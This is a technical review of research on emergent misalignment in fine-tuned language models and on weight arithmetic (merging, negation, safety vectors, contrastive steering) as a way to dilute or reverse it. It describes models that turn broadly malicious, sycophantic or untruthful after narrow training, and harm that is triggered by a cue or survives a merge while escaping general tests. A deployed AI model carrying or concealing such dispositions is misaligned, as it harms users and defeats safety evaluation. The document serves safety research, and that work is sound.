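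How much the persona matters depends on how the copy was trained. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, produced 0.3%. LoRA moved the model's internal signals toward the persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. Smaller LoRA adapters had a larger effect, with 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing character that writes bad code. However, the 7B and 14B versions showed no such peak at low rank. Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even under full fine-tuning, with about 22% misaligned answers.

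The results are less consistent in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The internal signals drifted back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

If the persona account is right, training two copies on different kinds of bad advice should strengthen the same character in both, so averaging them should preserve it. Averaging one of them with a harmless copy should weaken it.

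### One misaligned parent or two

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (September 2026), Luca Zhou and Emanuele Rodolà tested both cases. They averaged each of the bad-medical and risky-financial adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a partner at a range of mixing weights. Before merging, they rescaled the partner's delta to have the same norm as the harmful one in every part of the network that the adapters change. This norm-matching makes mixing weights comparable across partners.

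They measured retention, which for a merge with a harmless partner is the merged model's rate of misaligned answers divided by the undiluted harmful copy's rate, counting only coherent answers. With two misaligned parents, they divided instead by the weighted average of the parents' rates, so 100% would mean that each parent's misalignment carried over in proportion to its share of the merge. The original chat models gave no misaligned answers, so zero retention means that the merged model gave none either.

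| Partner's share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Proportional inheritance, harmless partner | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

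With two misaligned parents, the broad disposition survived almost fully at every mixing share. All the figures are a little below 100%, which might reflect a small real loss. But each model's figures are calculated relative to the same two parents' scores, so a parent score that came out too high by chance could lower all of them.

The harmless parent dominates the merge. Even when its share of the mix was small, the merged model kept less misalignment than the other parent's share would predict, and it kept almost none by an equal mix. Random switching between the parents can't explain these results, because it would keep half of the misalignment at an equal mix.

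### The narrow harm lasts longer

The harmful copies also learned the narrower habit of giving bad advice in their own field. Zhou and Rodolà measured this with a second set of eight questions, which put the general questions in a medical setting. For example, a question about being bored became one about being bored in a hospital. They wrote a matching set about finance themselves.

The narrow harm faded more slowly than the broad harm. Merges of Qwen's bad-medical copy retained 8 percentage points more of the narrow harm than of the broad harm when the partner's share was 0.1, and 27 points more when it was 0.4 (37% versus 10%). Across four copies and seven mixing weights, the narrow harm was significantly better preserved in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad harm in none. Most of the other six comparisons were at the ends of the range of mixing weights, where either little harm had faded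 or none was left.

A merged model can therefore look safer than it is. Someone who merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and then asks general questions might find almost nothing wrong, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice. Questions from the field of the harmful training could reveal the problem, but a tester may not know which field that is if the adapter's origin is unknown.

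This mistake is possible only over a fairly narrow range of shares, though. On Qwen, the broad harm had fallen to 37% by a share of 0.3, and the narrow harm reached the same level at 0.4. Beyond an equal mix, both harms are nearly gone.

Mixing harmless data into training can similarly leave harmful behavior that standard questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers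 to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also found that interleaving harmless examples with harmful ones reduced broad misalignment but left the narrow harm close to its full level.

These results are about training, not merging weights. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when a cue was present and went beyond anything in the training data. But Zhou and Rodolà asked only about the trained field, and nobody has tested whether their merged models would give broadly harmful answers to, say, a question about philosophy that mentions a hospital.

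### Other partners, thresholds and merge rules

To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of harmless partner, Zhou and Rodolà repeated the experiment on Llama with two others, an adapter trained for mathematics and one trained for retrieval. The narrow harm again outlasted the broad harm. The difference was significant in 22 of 28 comparisons, and none reversed. They also changed the judge's cutoffs, counting answers as misaligned if they scored below 20, 40 or 50 instead of 30, and requiring a coherence score of 40 or 60 instead of 50. Between 19 and 22 of the 28 comparisons in the original experiment stayed significant, and none reversed.

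The choice of merge rule changed how quickly both harms disappeared. These are the retention figures for Qwen's broad and narrow harm under three of the five rules they tried:

| Partner's share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, broad / narrow | 85% / 85% | 55% / 70% | 34% / 50% | 5% / 28% |
| DARE, broad / narrow | 86% / 85% | 56% / 76% | 30% / 55% | 7% / 33% |
| TIES, broad / narrow | 48% / 66% | 26% / 50% | 8% / 30% | 1% / 9% |

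At a share of 0.4, the weighted-average figures were 5% and 28% in the rule comparison and 10% and 37% in the main experiment. The rule comparison used about 480 coherent answers per figure and the main experiment about 1,400, so the difference gives a fair idea of the noise.

DARE behaved like the weighted average, as expected, since it leaves the merged weights unchanged on average. TIES preserved much less of the harm, and trimming may explain much of this. In a separate test without merging, Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the changes in each harmful delta. On Llama, that preserved 57% of the broad harm and 80% of the narrow. Multiplying these by the 63% and 82% that a weighted average keeps at a share of 0.1 gives 36% and 66%, close to the 39% and 65% that TIES kept. The same calculation for Qwen gives 63% and 73%, noticeably more than TIES kept, so trimming doesn't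 fully explain the loss there.

One control merged the adapters at their natural size, as people ordinarily do, instead of matching their norms. With the mathematics adapter, the results hardly changed. With a retrieval adapter that made the model strongly aligned, a 10% share removed both the broad and the narrow harm. The harmful delta still had 90% of its strength, so dilution can't be the cause, and the retrieval adapter must have counteracted the delta.

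All of these results depend on a judge model. A second judge from another developer agreed closely with it across 621 answers (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one person agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers. Zhou and Rodolà say that readers may prefer to treat the medical results as the main evidence, because Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves. They merged only adapters, not whole models, and Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that this difference may matter. If full fine-tuning stores a harmful lesson differently from LoRA, the lesson may also fade differently. The experiments also cover only two mid-sized chat models, and emergent misalignment is stronger in more capable ones.

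### Why half the training leaves almost none of the disposition

Suppose that each harmful delta has a part g that strengthens the shared persona and a part of its own, so that a = g + m for the medical copy and b = g + f for the financial one. The even merge is

(a + b)/2 = g + (m + f)/2,

which keeps all of g. Merging the medical copy with a harmless delta h gives (g + m + h)/2, with only half of g. The persona studies support the first half of this. Nadaf found that three separately trained harmful adapters moved the model's internal signals in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random adapters.

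Nadaf's own merge is only an apparent counterexample. Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different domain. Three of the four adapters each raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers more on their own than the merge did. But a single adapter already brought this measure close to its ceiling, so adding others that pushed it in the same direction had little room to raise it further. The measure is also a poor gauge of misalignment, since training on a mixture of harmless data from four domains raised it almost as much as the merge did (115.2 against 115.6).

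The algebra doesn't explain why half of g leaves 1% of the misalignment instead of half. The behaviour seems to have a threshold. Nadaf's injections had a similar pattern. As Nadaf increased the strength of the injected persona in steps, the rate of misaligned answers barely rose at first, from 0.0% to 0.3%, then climbed to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%.

Averaging log-odds roughly predicted how refusals survive a merge, but it doesn't reproduce the shape of these curves. The harmful disposition holds up better than the formula predicts while the harmful copy's share is large, then drops sharply. Suppose the harmful copy gives misaligned answers 30% of the time. To match the 78% that Qwen retained when the harmless partner's share was 0.1, the partner would have to misbehave about 1.4% of the time, but then an equal mix would retain 24%, not the observed 1%. A partner that misbehaves once in 50,000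 answers would match the 1%, but the merge would then retain only about 46% when the partner's share was 0.1.

A threshold also means that the harmless parent mostly prevails because the base model was already harmless, and anything that weakens the harmful training enough lets the base model's behaviour return. When Zhou and Rodolà merged Qwen's bad-medical copy with a random adapter, which has no disposition to contribute, the copy retained 38% of its broad harm, compared with 51% when the partner was a real harmless adapter at a share of 0.25. (They give the random adapter's share as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another, but the figures fit 0.25.) Shrinking the harmful delta with no partner pointed the same way. Only the retrieval adapter at its natural size seems to have prevailed through its own effect.

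Testing an even merge with the mathematics adapter on mathematics problems would check this, since a merge that had reverted to the base model would solve them no better than the base model does.

Training experiments point to the same imbalance. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used narrow data to make models misaligned, then trained them on good answers from each of 12 combinations of topic and task. Most of the 12 combinations removed nearly all the misalignment, whichever task had caused it. This result calls for some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* also found very fast recovery and traced it largely to the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could be pushed into misalignment and out again repeatedly.

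Zhou and Rodolà attribute the earlier loss of broad harm to its being stored less redundantly. When they kept a random 60% of the changes in a harmful delta, about 30% of the narrow harm survived on Qwen, but never more than about 10% of the broad harm on either model. Another possibility is that bad medical advice is supported by both the general persona and a specific habit of answering medical questions badly, while harmful answers to general questions are supported only by the persona. Nadaf found that the narrow harm disappeared along with the persona, which suggests that the persona accounts for much of the harm even in the trained field.

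### An ability that neither parent has

Zhou and Rodolà looked at whether merging can create a broad disposition as well as dilute one. They used activation oracles, adapters that teach a model to answer questions about another model's internal signals. One parent had learned to classify those signals and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle, trained on both tasks, could sometimes extract a secret word that the model it was examining had learned to conceal, though nobody had taught it to do so. It succeeded on 23.7% of the prompts, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%.

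No merge of the two parents came near this. Every merge tried scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, though the best one kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill. The two parents' deltas were almost orthogonal, so they were not cancelling each other. The merges fell short because every weighted sum of two deltas lies in the plane they span, and on the Qwen model the best such sum accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's delta. Gradually adding the missing part restored the ability almost linearly, but the missing part scored zero on its own.

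This makes it less likely that weighted averaging could turn two harmless parents into a broadly harmful model, at least if the harmful disposition needs changes that neither parent has. But the evidence covers only one ability in one kind of adapter, and merging might still produce a simpler disposition. If two copies had each moved a third of the way toward the malicious persona, adding their deltas at full strength might push the merged model past the threshold even though both parents seemed harmless.

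### When does an unsafe model spoil the merge?

These results seem to contradict Hammoud and colleagues' claim that "one bad model spoils the bunch", which at least their Mistral merges supported. Three differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

One difference is the size of the deltas. Norm-matching gave both partners equal influence, whereas Hammoud and colleagues merged public models whose deltas could be any size. Size can matter a lot. A 10% share of the retrieval adapter at its natural size had more effect than a 40% share of an ordinary partner at matched size. A specialist that had moved a long way from the chat model could overwhelm it in the same way. However, size can't explain why the harmless side won in the matched experiments.

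The results may also differ because the researchers measured different kinds of harm. Hammoud and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful prompts, while Zhou and Rodolà counted harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues' comparison copies show that a model can have either problem without the other. A merged model could therefore lose its broad misalignment and still be too willing to help with dangerous requests, but nobody has run both tests on the same merges. The choice of measure can't explain all the differences, because Farn and colleagues, like Hammoud and colleagues, counted answers to harmful requests, and their medically tuned Llama lost most of its added harm when they averaged it with the original chat model.

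The result seems to depend most on whether the safe behaviour was in the base model or in one parent's delta. In the tests by Zhou and Rodolà and by Farn and colleagues, the base model was a safe chat model and the harm was in one parent's delta, so averaging shrank the harm. If the base model is only pretrained, the safety training is in one parent's delta, and averaging shrinks that instead. That would fit the tests in which giving the pretrained model a 10% share eliminated Qwen's advantage at recognising hateful text. On this view, averaging can weaken any disposition that only one parent acquired, and the base model's own disposition is more likely to survive.

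A disposition that only one parent has doesn't always fade in a merge. In Thakkar and colleagues' medical merge, a 30% share for the chat model made most answers safe, even though the specialist had never had safety training, so strongly trained refusals can evidently survive heavy dilution. The persona in the bad-medical adapters may have been so easy to dilute because it came from a short course of narrow training. A copy trained at length to be malicious on every subject would better test whether the merged model always ends up harmless, and the base model's advantage would probably be smaller.

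### What the count of misaligned answers hides

Suppose every harmful answer scores 20 for alignment, and the cutoff is 30. If the merge raised each score to 40, the count of harmful answers would fall to zero, but the result would be a compromise because every answer would still be fairly bad. The count would also fall to zero if every score rose to 95, as in a full return to normal. So we can't tell from the 1% that remains at an equal mix whether the merge produced a compromise or a full return to normal.

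Moving the thresholds is of limited help. Zhou and Rodolà used the other cutoffs to check whether the narrow harm still outlasted the broad, and they report how many comparisons stayed significant. They don't report how much misalignment was left at each cutoff, which would show whether answers were gathering just above 30. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different scores in practice, so a rate based on a cutoff of 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

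Leaving out incoherent answers can also mislead. If a harmful copy gives 30 misaligned answers in 100 and the merge garbles 20 of those 30, the rate among coherent answers drops from 30% to 12.5% even though no answer improved. Drake and Eberstadt instead divide by all the answers, coherent or not, but their rate would also drop.

The average over questions can also hide sudden changes. In Nadaf's harmful model, the rate was zero on some questions and nearly half on others. When Dubiński and colleagues raised the proportion of insecure code in training, the overall rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose steadily, but on some questions it peaked partway and then fell. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions using the model's internal signals from before any harmful training.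 As with refusals, a smooth curve may therefore hide questions that each switch at a different mixing weight.

The kind of harm can change too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, trained on 13 datasets, for eight misaligned behaviours. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ widely in which of these behaviours they showed. A merge that kept 40% of the misaligned answers might therefore lose every violent answer and keep the deceptive ones, or the reverse.

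Zhou and Rodolà saved the judge's scores for every answer, so they could settle part of this without running another model, by plotting the distribution of alignment scores for each question at each mixing weight. A single peak that moves gradually from low to high would indicate a compromise. If there are instead two peaks that stay in place while one shrinks and the other grows, that would indicate a mixture. When Nadaf removed the persona directions during training, the scores moved to a single high peak, as they would if all the model's answers had returned to normal.

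## Does subtracting a harmful copy's training give the opposite disposition?

When averaging dilutes a harmful copy's training, the merged model behaves at best about as well as the base model. Subtraction might do better, because if adding a delta makes a model cruel, subtracting the same delta from the base model might make it kinder than it was.

Researchers call this operation negation. A developer trains a copy of the base model to misbehave, for example by fine-tuning it on abusive comments, then multiplies the copy's delta, a, by a scale s and subtracts it from the base model:

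M = W − s·a.

When the weight changes are small, the next-word scores shift almost in proportion to them, so if the bad training raised the score of an insult by 2, negation at a scale of 1 lowers it by about 2. Negation therefore approximately reverses the training, including anything the copy may have learned besides the bad behaviour.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

In a foundational 2022 experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments rated above 0.8 for toxicity, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They used a classifier to measure the toxicity of 1,000 generated texts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text to check whether the model could still handle ordinary language.

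| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Copy trained on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Base model minus the toxic delta | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Copy trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Base model plus a random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

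Gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the toxic comments less likely, eliminated toxic text but ruined the model. A random change of the same size as the delta had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Training on non-toxic comments removed less toxicity than negation and reduced fluency slightly more.

The log-odds formula that roughly predicted refusal rates can also be applied here, with the delta's sign reversed. It predicts that subtracting the whole delta would cut the share of toxic texts to about 0.2%. The measured share was 0.8%, which the formula would give at a scale of 0.56, so the result is about what a partial reversal would produce.

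However, a neutral model and a positively kind one could both score near zero for toxicity, so this test can't show whether negation produced the opposite disposition or just removed the original one.

The image experiments suggest that subtraction removes an ability rather than reversing it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks, such as recognising digits or traffic signs, and negated each delta. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A classifier that had learned the reverse of a task would avoid the right answers and score below chance, which is at most 10% because each task has at least ten categories. On average, then, the negated classifiers had become worse at the tasks but not systematically wrong.

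### Why removing a trait doesn't reverse it

A personality scale is a better test because it has two ends. Sun and colleagues subtracted each of their ten Big Five deltas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at full strength and gave the model the interview questionnaire again. If subtraction reversed the trait, subtracting the high-extraversion delta would make the model less extraverted, and subtracting the low-extraversion delta would make it more extraverted.

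| Trait | Base model | Minus the high copy's delta | Minus the low copy's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait delta increased the score, but all ten scores are below the base model's. Subtracting the low copy's delta gave a higher score only in comparison with subtracting the high copy's delta. The first lowered the score by 0.5 points on average, and the second lowered it by 1.4. The average drop across the two was about one point, and the choice of delta moved the result by less than half a point either way.

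The interview prompt told the model to imagine being a real person, but the negated models gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The judge scored each trait from 1, for a participant who doesn't have it at all, to 5, with 3 as neutral, and could easily have given a disclaimer a 1 on every trait. In that case the neuroticism score of 1.30 would not mean that the model had become calm, since a model that denied having feelings would score the same.

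Sun and colleagues blame the overlap between the deltas, which all point in somewhat similar directions. In symbols, let g be the average of the high and low copies' deltas, and t half their difference. The high copy's delta is then g + t and the low copy's is g − t, so the two subtractions give

W − g − t and W − g + t.

In both cases, subtraction gives t, the part that differs between the two trainings, the intended sign. It also removes g, the part they share, which here probably includes talking about oneself like a person with feelings and habits.

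g does not simply raise every trait score, because the high and low copies average above the base model only on extraversion and neuroticism, not on all five traits. The cap at 5 may hide some of the effect, but the general fall in scores after subtraction looks more like damage to the model's ability to play a person than the reverse of a gain. Sun and colleagues tried only a scale of 1, and a smaller one might have done less damage.

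Truthfulness is another disposition that subtraction can't supply. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, trained one LoRA adapter for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions and another on false answers that ChatGPT had written to the same instructions. The first model answered 31.3% of tricky questions truthfully, and the second 8.1%. Subtracting the second adapter from the first raised the truthful share only to 32.3%, at the best scale they found. That scale was just 0.2, because larger ones made the text repetitive. The copy trained on falsehoods still had to write fluent, well-organised answers, so its adapter held those abilities too. Even a perfectly clean subtraction would only discourage the model from making things up, because it could not add facts the model had never learned.

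### Losing other skills along with the target

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, measured the damage to other abilities more thoroughly, in networks that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. They started with a network trained on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they subtracted the delta of a copy specialised in it, then tested the resulting network on all ten.

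At full strength, five of the subtractions worked roughly as intended. The target task's success rate fell to 15% or less, and the other tasks kept 58% of their original success on average. Three subtractions failed to remove the target task, and in two of those its success rate was still 100%. In the last two cases, the target task failed, but so did all the others.

Wang and colleagues then tuned the strength of the five successful edits and tested them from new starting positions. All five target tasks failed in all 20 trials. The other tasks kept 52% of their success on average, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another, and every edit badly hurt at least one unrelated task. A random change of the same size reduced the target task's success by only 25%, so the direction of the change mattered, as it did with GPT-2.

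A robot that can no longer open a drawer has lost a skill without gaining an opposite one, and the loss may not be permanent. When Wang and colleagues retrained one edited network, it recovered so quickly that they think subtraction masks a behaviour instead of erasing it. If this also holds for harmful dispositions in language models, later fine-tuning could bring them back.

### A safety vector made from an unsafe copy

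Developers can also use negation to repair a model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data consisting of instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics. As in other studies, the tuned copies answered harmful requests far more often. Their method, RESTA, aims to restore the lost refusals through arithmetic on the model's weights.

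The obvious source is the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version, but that difference contains helpfulness training as well as safety training. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made the chat model unsafe, by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, and subtracted this unsafe copy from the chat model. They called the result the safety vector. If u is the unsafe copy's delta, then the safety vector is −u, and adding half of it to a tuned copy T gives

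M = T − 0.5u.

So the method subtracts harmful training from a model that was never directly trained on it. It assumes that harmless tuning moves the weights some distance in the direction opposite the safety vector. The repair is perfect if that distance is exactly half the vector's length, and it overshoots if the distance is shorter.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had GPT-4 count harmful answers to their own set of 550 harmful questions. These are the averages over the five tuned copies:

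| Harmful answers (%) | LoRA tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| After tuning on harmless data | 33.57 | 22.16 |
| With half the safety vector added | 13.22 | 4.68 |
| With DARE applied to the tuned delta first | 12.17 | 4.34 |

The 100 training questions came from this same set, which makes the result look better than it should, but the repair also worked on other questions. On a separate set of 196, adding the vector to the fully fine-tuned copies cut harmful answers from 10.6% to 1.54%, almost exactly the chat model's rate. The repair worked less well in other languages. When the researchers translated their questions into Vietnamese, the vector cut the LoRA copies' average rate of harmful answers from 53.59% to 27.39%, still far above the chat model's 10.20%.

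The repair lowered skill scores by an average of 2.41% of their value for LoRA copies and 0.47% for fully fine-tuned ones. None of the skill tests measured whether the model had begun refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

On one set of 200 toxic questions, the repaired copies from full fine-tuning gave harmful answers 0.65% of the time, against 1.51% for the chat model. That gap is less than two answers per copy, too small to show that the method did more than restore the old disposition. In general, the repaired models moved back toward the chat model, and the refusals they regained were ones it already had.

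### Subtracting only the harmful part

Another remedy is to split the bad delta before subtracting it. Hu, Li and colleagues did this with their truthful and untruthful adapters, one row of the weight matrix at a time:

1. Scale both adapters' rows to length 1 and add them. The sum points halfway between them, and the researchers treat it as the direction of general ability.
2. Split the untruthful row into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. The second part stands for the untruthfulness.
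3. Subtract only the second part, multiplied by a scale λ, from the truthful row.

The sum and the difference of two vectors of equal length are always at right angles. The part that step 3 removes therefore lies exactly along the difference between the two rows. If the rows have the same length, and v and w are the truthful and untruthful ones, the result is

v + (λ/2)(v − w).

This subtraction extrapolates past the good copy and away from the untruthful one, like a merge that gives the untruthful copy a mixing weight of −λ/2.

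Hu, Li and colleagues isolated the untruthful part of the harmful copy's training and subtracted only that. This let them use a scale of 2, ten times the best scale for direct subtraction, without the text becoming repetitive. Truthful answers rose from 31.3% to 34.6%, which was better than direct subtraction achieved, but the gain was small compared with the 23-point gap between the two parents. With adapters trained on a different set of instructions, truthful answers rose from 25.0% to 25.5% at best.

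Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, looked for the shared part in a wider pool of models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on toxic text and collected seven other public fine-tunes of it, trained on material such as physics books and general instructions. In each layer, they searched for directions along which all the deltas act. They projected each candidate direction onto the space of each delta in turn and kept it if it came through nearly unchanged, with a cutoff of 0.85 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap. For two deltas, that cutoff corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. They then removed the toxic delta's component along the shared directions and subtracted the rest from the base model.

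| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average on four skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtracting the whole toxic delta | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtracting only the unshared part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two skill averages because each toxicity test had its own toxic delta. The paper reports a 47% reduction on ToxiGen, but the score fell by 47 points, which is 59% of the base model's score. A rival method, which uses the network's internal signals to find the rows of weights responsible for toxicity, did about as well overall, with 39.9 on ToxiGen, 5.17 on RealToxicityPrompts and 34.9 on the skill tests.

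Subtracting the whole delta barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen and lowered skill scores by more than four points. Damirchi and colleagues say that the part of the delta shared with other models limits how much toxicity can be removed before other abilities suffer. Which part counts as shared depends on the pool of models used for comparison. Subtraction harmed skills most when they used only two other models, and the harm shrank as they added more. Comparing the toxic copy with a pool of similar models can't identify everything it has in common with ordinary ones.

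### Subtracting one copy from its opposite

The most direct remedy is to train the opposite disposition as well. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, call their method contrastive weight steering. They ask a model simple questions under an instruction to show some trait, such as flattering the user, and again under an instruction to do the opposite. They then remove the instructions and train one LoRA copy on each set of answers, so that each copy learns to behave that way unprompted. Subtracting one copy from the other gives a direction,

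d = A − B = a − b,

and adding a multiple of d to a model should strengthen the trait, while subtracting it should weaken the trait. Because both copies learned from the same kind of questions and answers, whatever their deltas have in common cancels. Rofin and colleagues' difference-only film-review models used the same formula.

Fierro and Roger ran three sets of experiments, mainly comparing weight steering with activation steering, which edits the network's internal signals instead of its weights. They report that weight steering often carried over further than activation steering to situations unlike the training examples before it damaged general abilities.

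The first concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On questions far from the training examples, activation steering had little effect. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the answers claimed and not just their tone. The researchers also trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it with users who were always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction partly undid the deference the model had learned, and the model kept its gains on the task.

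Next they pushed models toward "evil" behaviour and gave them multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. Weight steering carried over to direct answers better than activation steering did. When the models reasoned before answering, their reasoning and final choice also disagreed more often under activation steering, although the results depended a good deal on the exact question format.

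The refusal experiment started with a model trained to answer every school mathematics problem. The researchers had examples of refusals only for a narrow set of flagrantly harmful questions, and they tested the model on harmful questions phrased like school mathematics. Weight steering made it refuse these, while activation steering based on the same examples didn't. But mixing the refusal examples into ordinary training also worked surprisingly well on these questions, so this experiment gives less reason to prefer weight steering over training than the other two do.

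The evidence on side effects is limited because the researchers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests. Such tests can miss losses like the one in the personality models that began disclaiming feelings.

The "evil" direction can also serve as a warning signal. When someone fine-tunes a model, the cosine between the new delta and this direction shows how far the training moved the model that way. With a few exceptions, this cosine separated training data that cause emergent misalignment from harmless data, without anyone having to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary. A direction made from misbehaviour that people can recognise may miss subtler kinds. A model that arrives at harmful choices by reasoning through a new situation might also show no sign of it in its weights beforehand.

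A direction that matters in a network's internal signals may not matter in its weights. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment by removing persona directions from the internal signals during training, but removing the same directions from the computed weight adjustments had no effect. Monitoring or editing weights therefore requires finding the relevant directions in the weights themselves.

### What two conflicting parents share, and where they differ

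The split into a shared part g and an opposed part t works for any two parents, not just the Big Five copies. The arithmetic used on conflicting copies then comes down to how much of each part it keeps:

| Operation | Shared part g | Opposed part t |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two parents | Kept once | Cancelled |
| Add both deltas to the base model | Kept twice | Cancelled |
| Subtract one parent's delta from the base model | Removed once | Reversed |
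| Subtract one parent from the other | Cancelled | Kept twice |

Averaging a flatterer with a blunt critic therefore discards their disagreement, while subtracting one from the other isolates it. Ilharco and colleagues used the same cancellation to improve a skill, classifying sentiment in Yelp reviews. They took a delta trained on labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between two deltas trained on the plain text of each site. Accuracy on one model rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, close to the 93.4% from training on labelled Yelp reviews.

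Damirchi and colleagues saw the shared part accumulate when they added four style deltas to an image generator, three for different animation styles and one for pixel art. The images were degraded and the pixel art style disappeared. When they added only the part unique to each style, all four styles survived. Similarly, when several parents with related training are merged, what most of them have in common can hide the trait on which one differs.

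The opposed part may include unintended differences, because t contains every difference between the two copies. If the flattering answers were also longer, subtracting the flattery direction would shorten the model's answers. If the copies were trained on different material, like Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis's simple and complex writers, t would also contain the difference in subject matter.

Contrastive steering also has a source of good behaviour that plain negation lacks. Subtracting the direction from the base model gives

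W − s(a − b) = W − s·a + s·b,

so the result includes the training of the copy that learned the opposite disposition. If a model steered away from flattery becomes blunt, some of the bluntness may come from the blunt copy. A harmful copy's delta contains no such examples of the opposite, and subtracting it can at best discourage the harm.

A test with the ten Big Five copies could show how much this matters. It would add t to the base model to make one new model and subtract t from the base model to make another, so neither would lose g. If losing g caused the disclaimers, neither model should produce them, and their extraversion scores should be on opposite sides of the base model's 2.80.

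## When does a merge of conflicting copies break down?

A merge breaks down when the resulting model doesn't work, whereas compromise, mixture, dominance and cancellation all leave a working model. The most direct evidence on when breakdown happens comes from Gilestro (2026), *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Gilestro treats merging as a kind of breeding and asks what stops two networks from producing a working offspring.

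### Parents taught contradictory conventions

Gilestro built 39 pairs of LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 chat models, using 13 training conditions with three random seeds each. The adapters learned small tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic and list puzzles. In some pairs, the two adapters learned contradictory conventions for the same prompts. For example, they learned to sort a list in opposite directions when the prompt didn't state one. In other pairs, both adapters learned the same convention from the same prompts. A third group trained for longer on unrelated tasks, which moved their weights apart without creating a conflict.

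Before merging each pair, Gilestro gave both parents the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. A second count included only questions on which both parents were confident, judged by the probabilities they gave to their own answers. The second count should be the better guide to whether merging does harm, because a parent that performs at chance on a subject will often disagree with one that performs well, and merging those two may do no harm. Gilestro then measured the merge penalty, the accuracy a merged model loses compared with giving each task to the parent trained on it.

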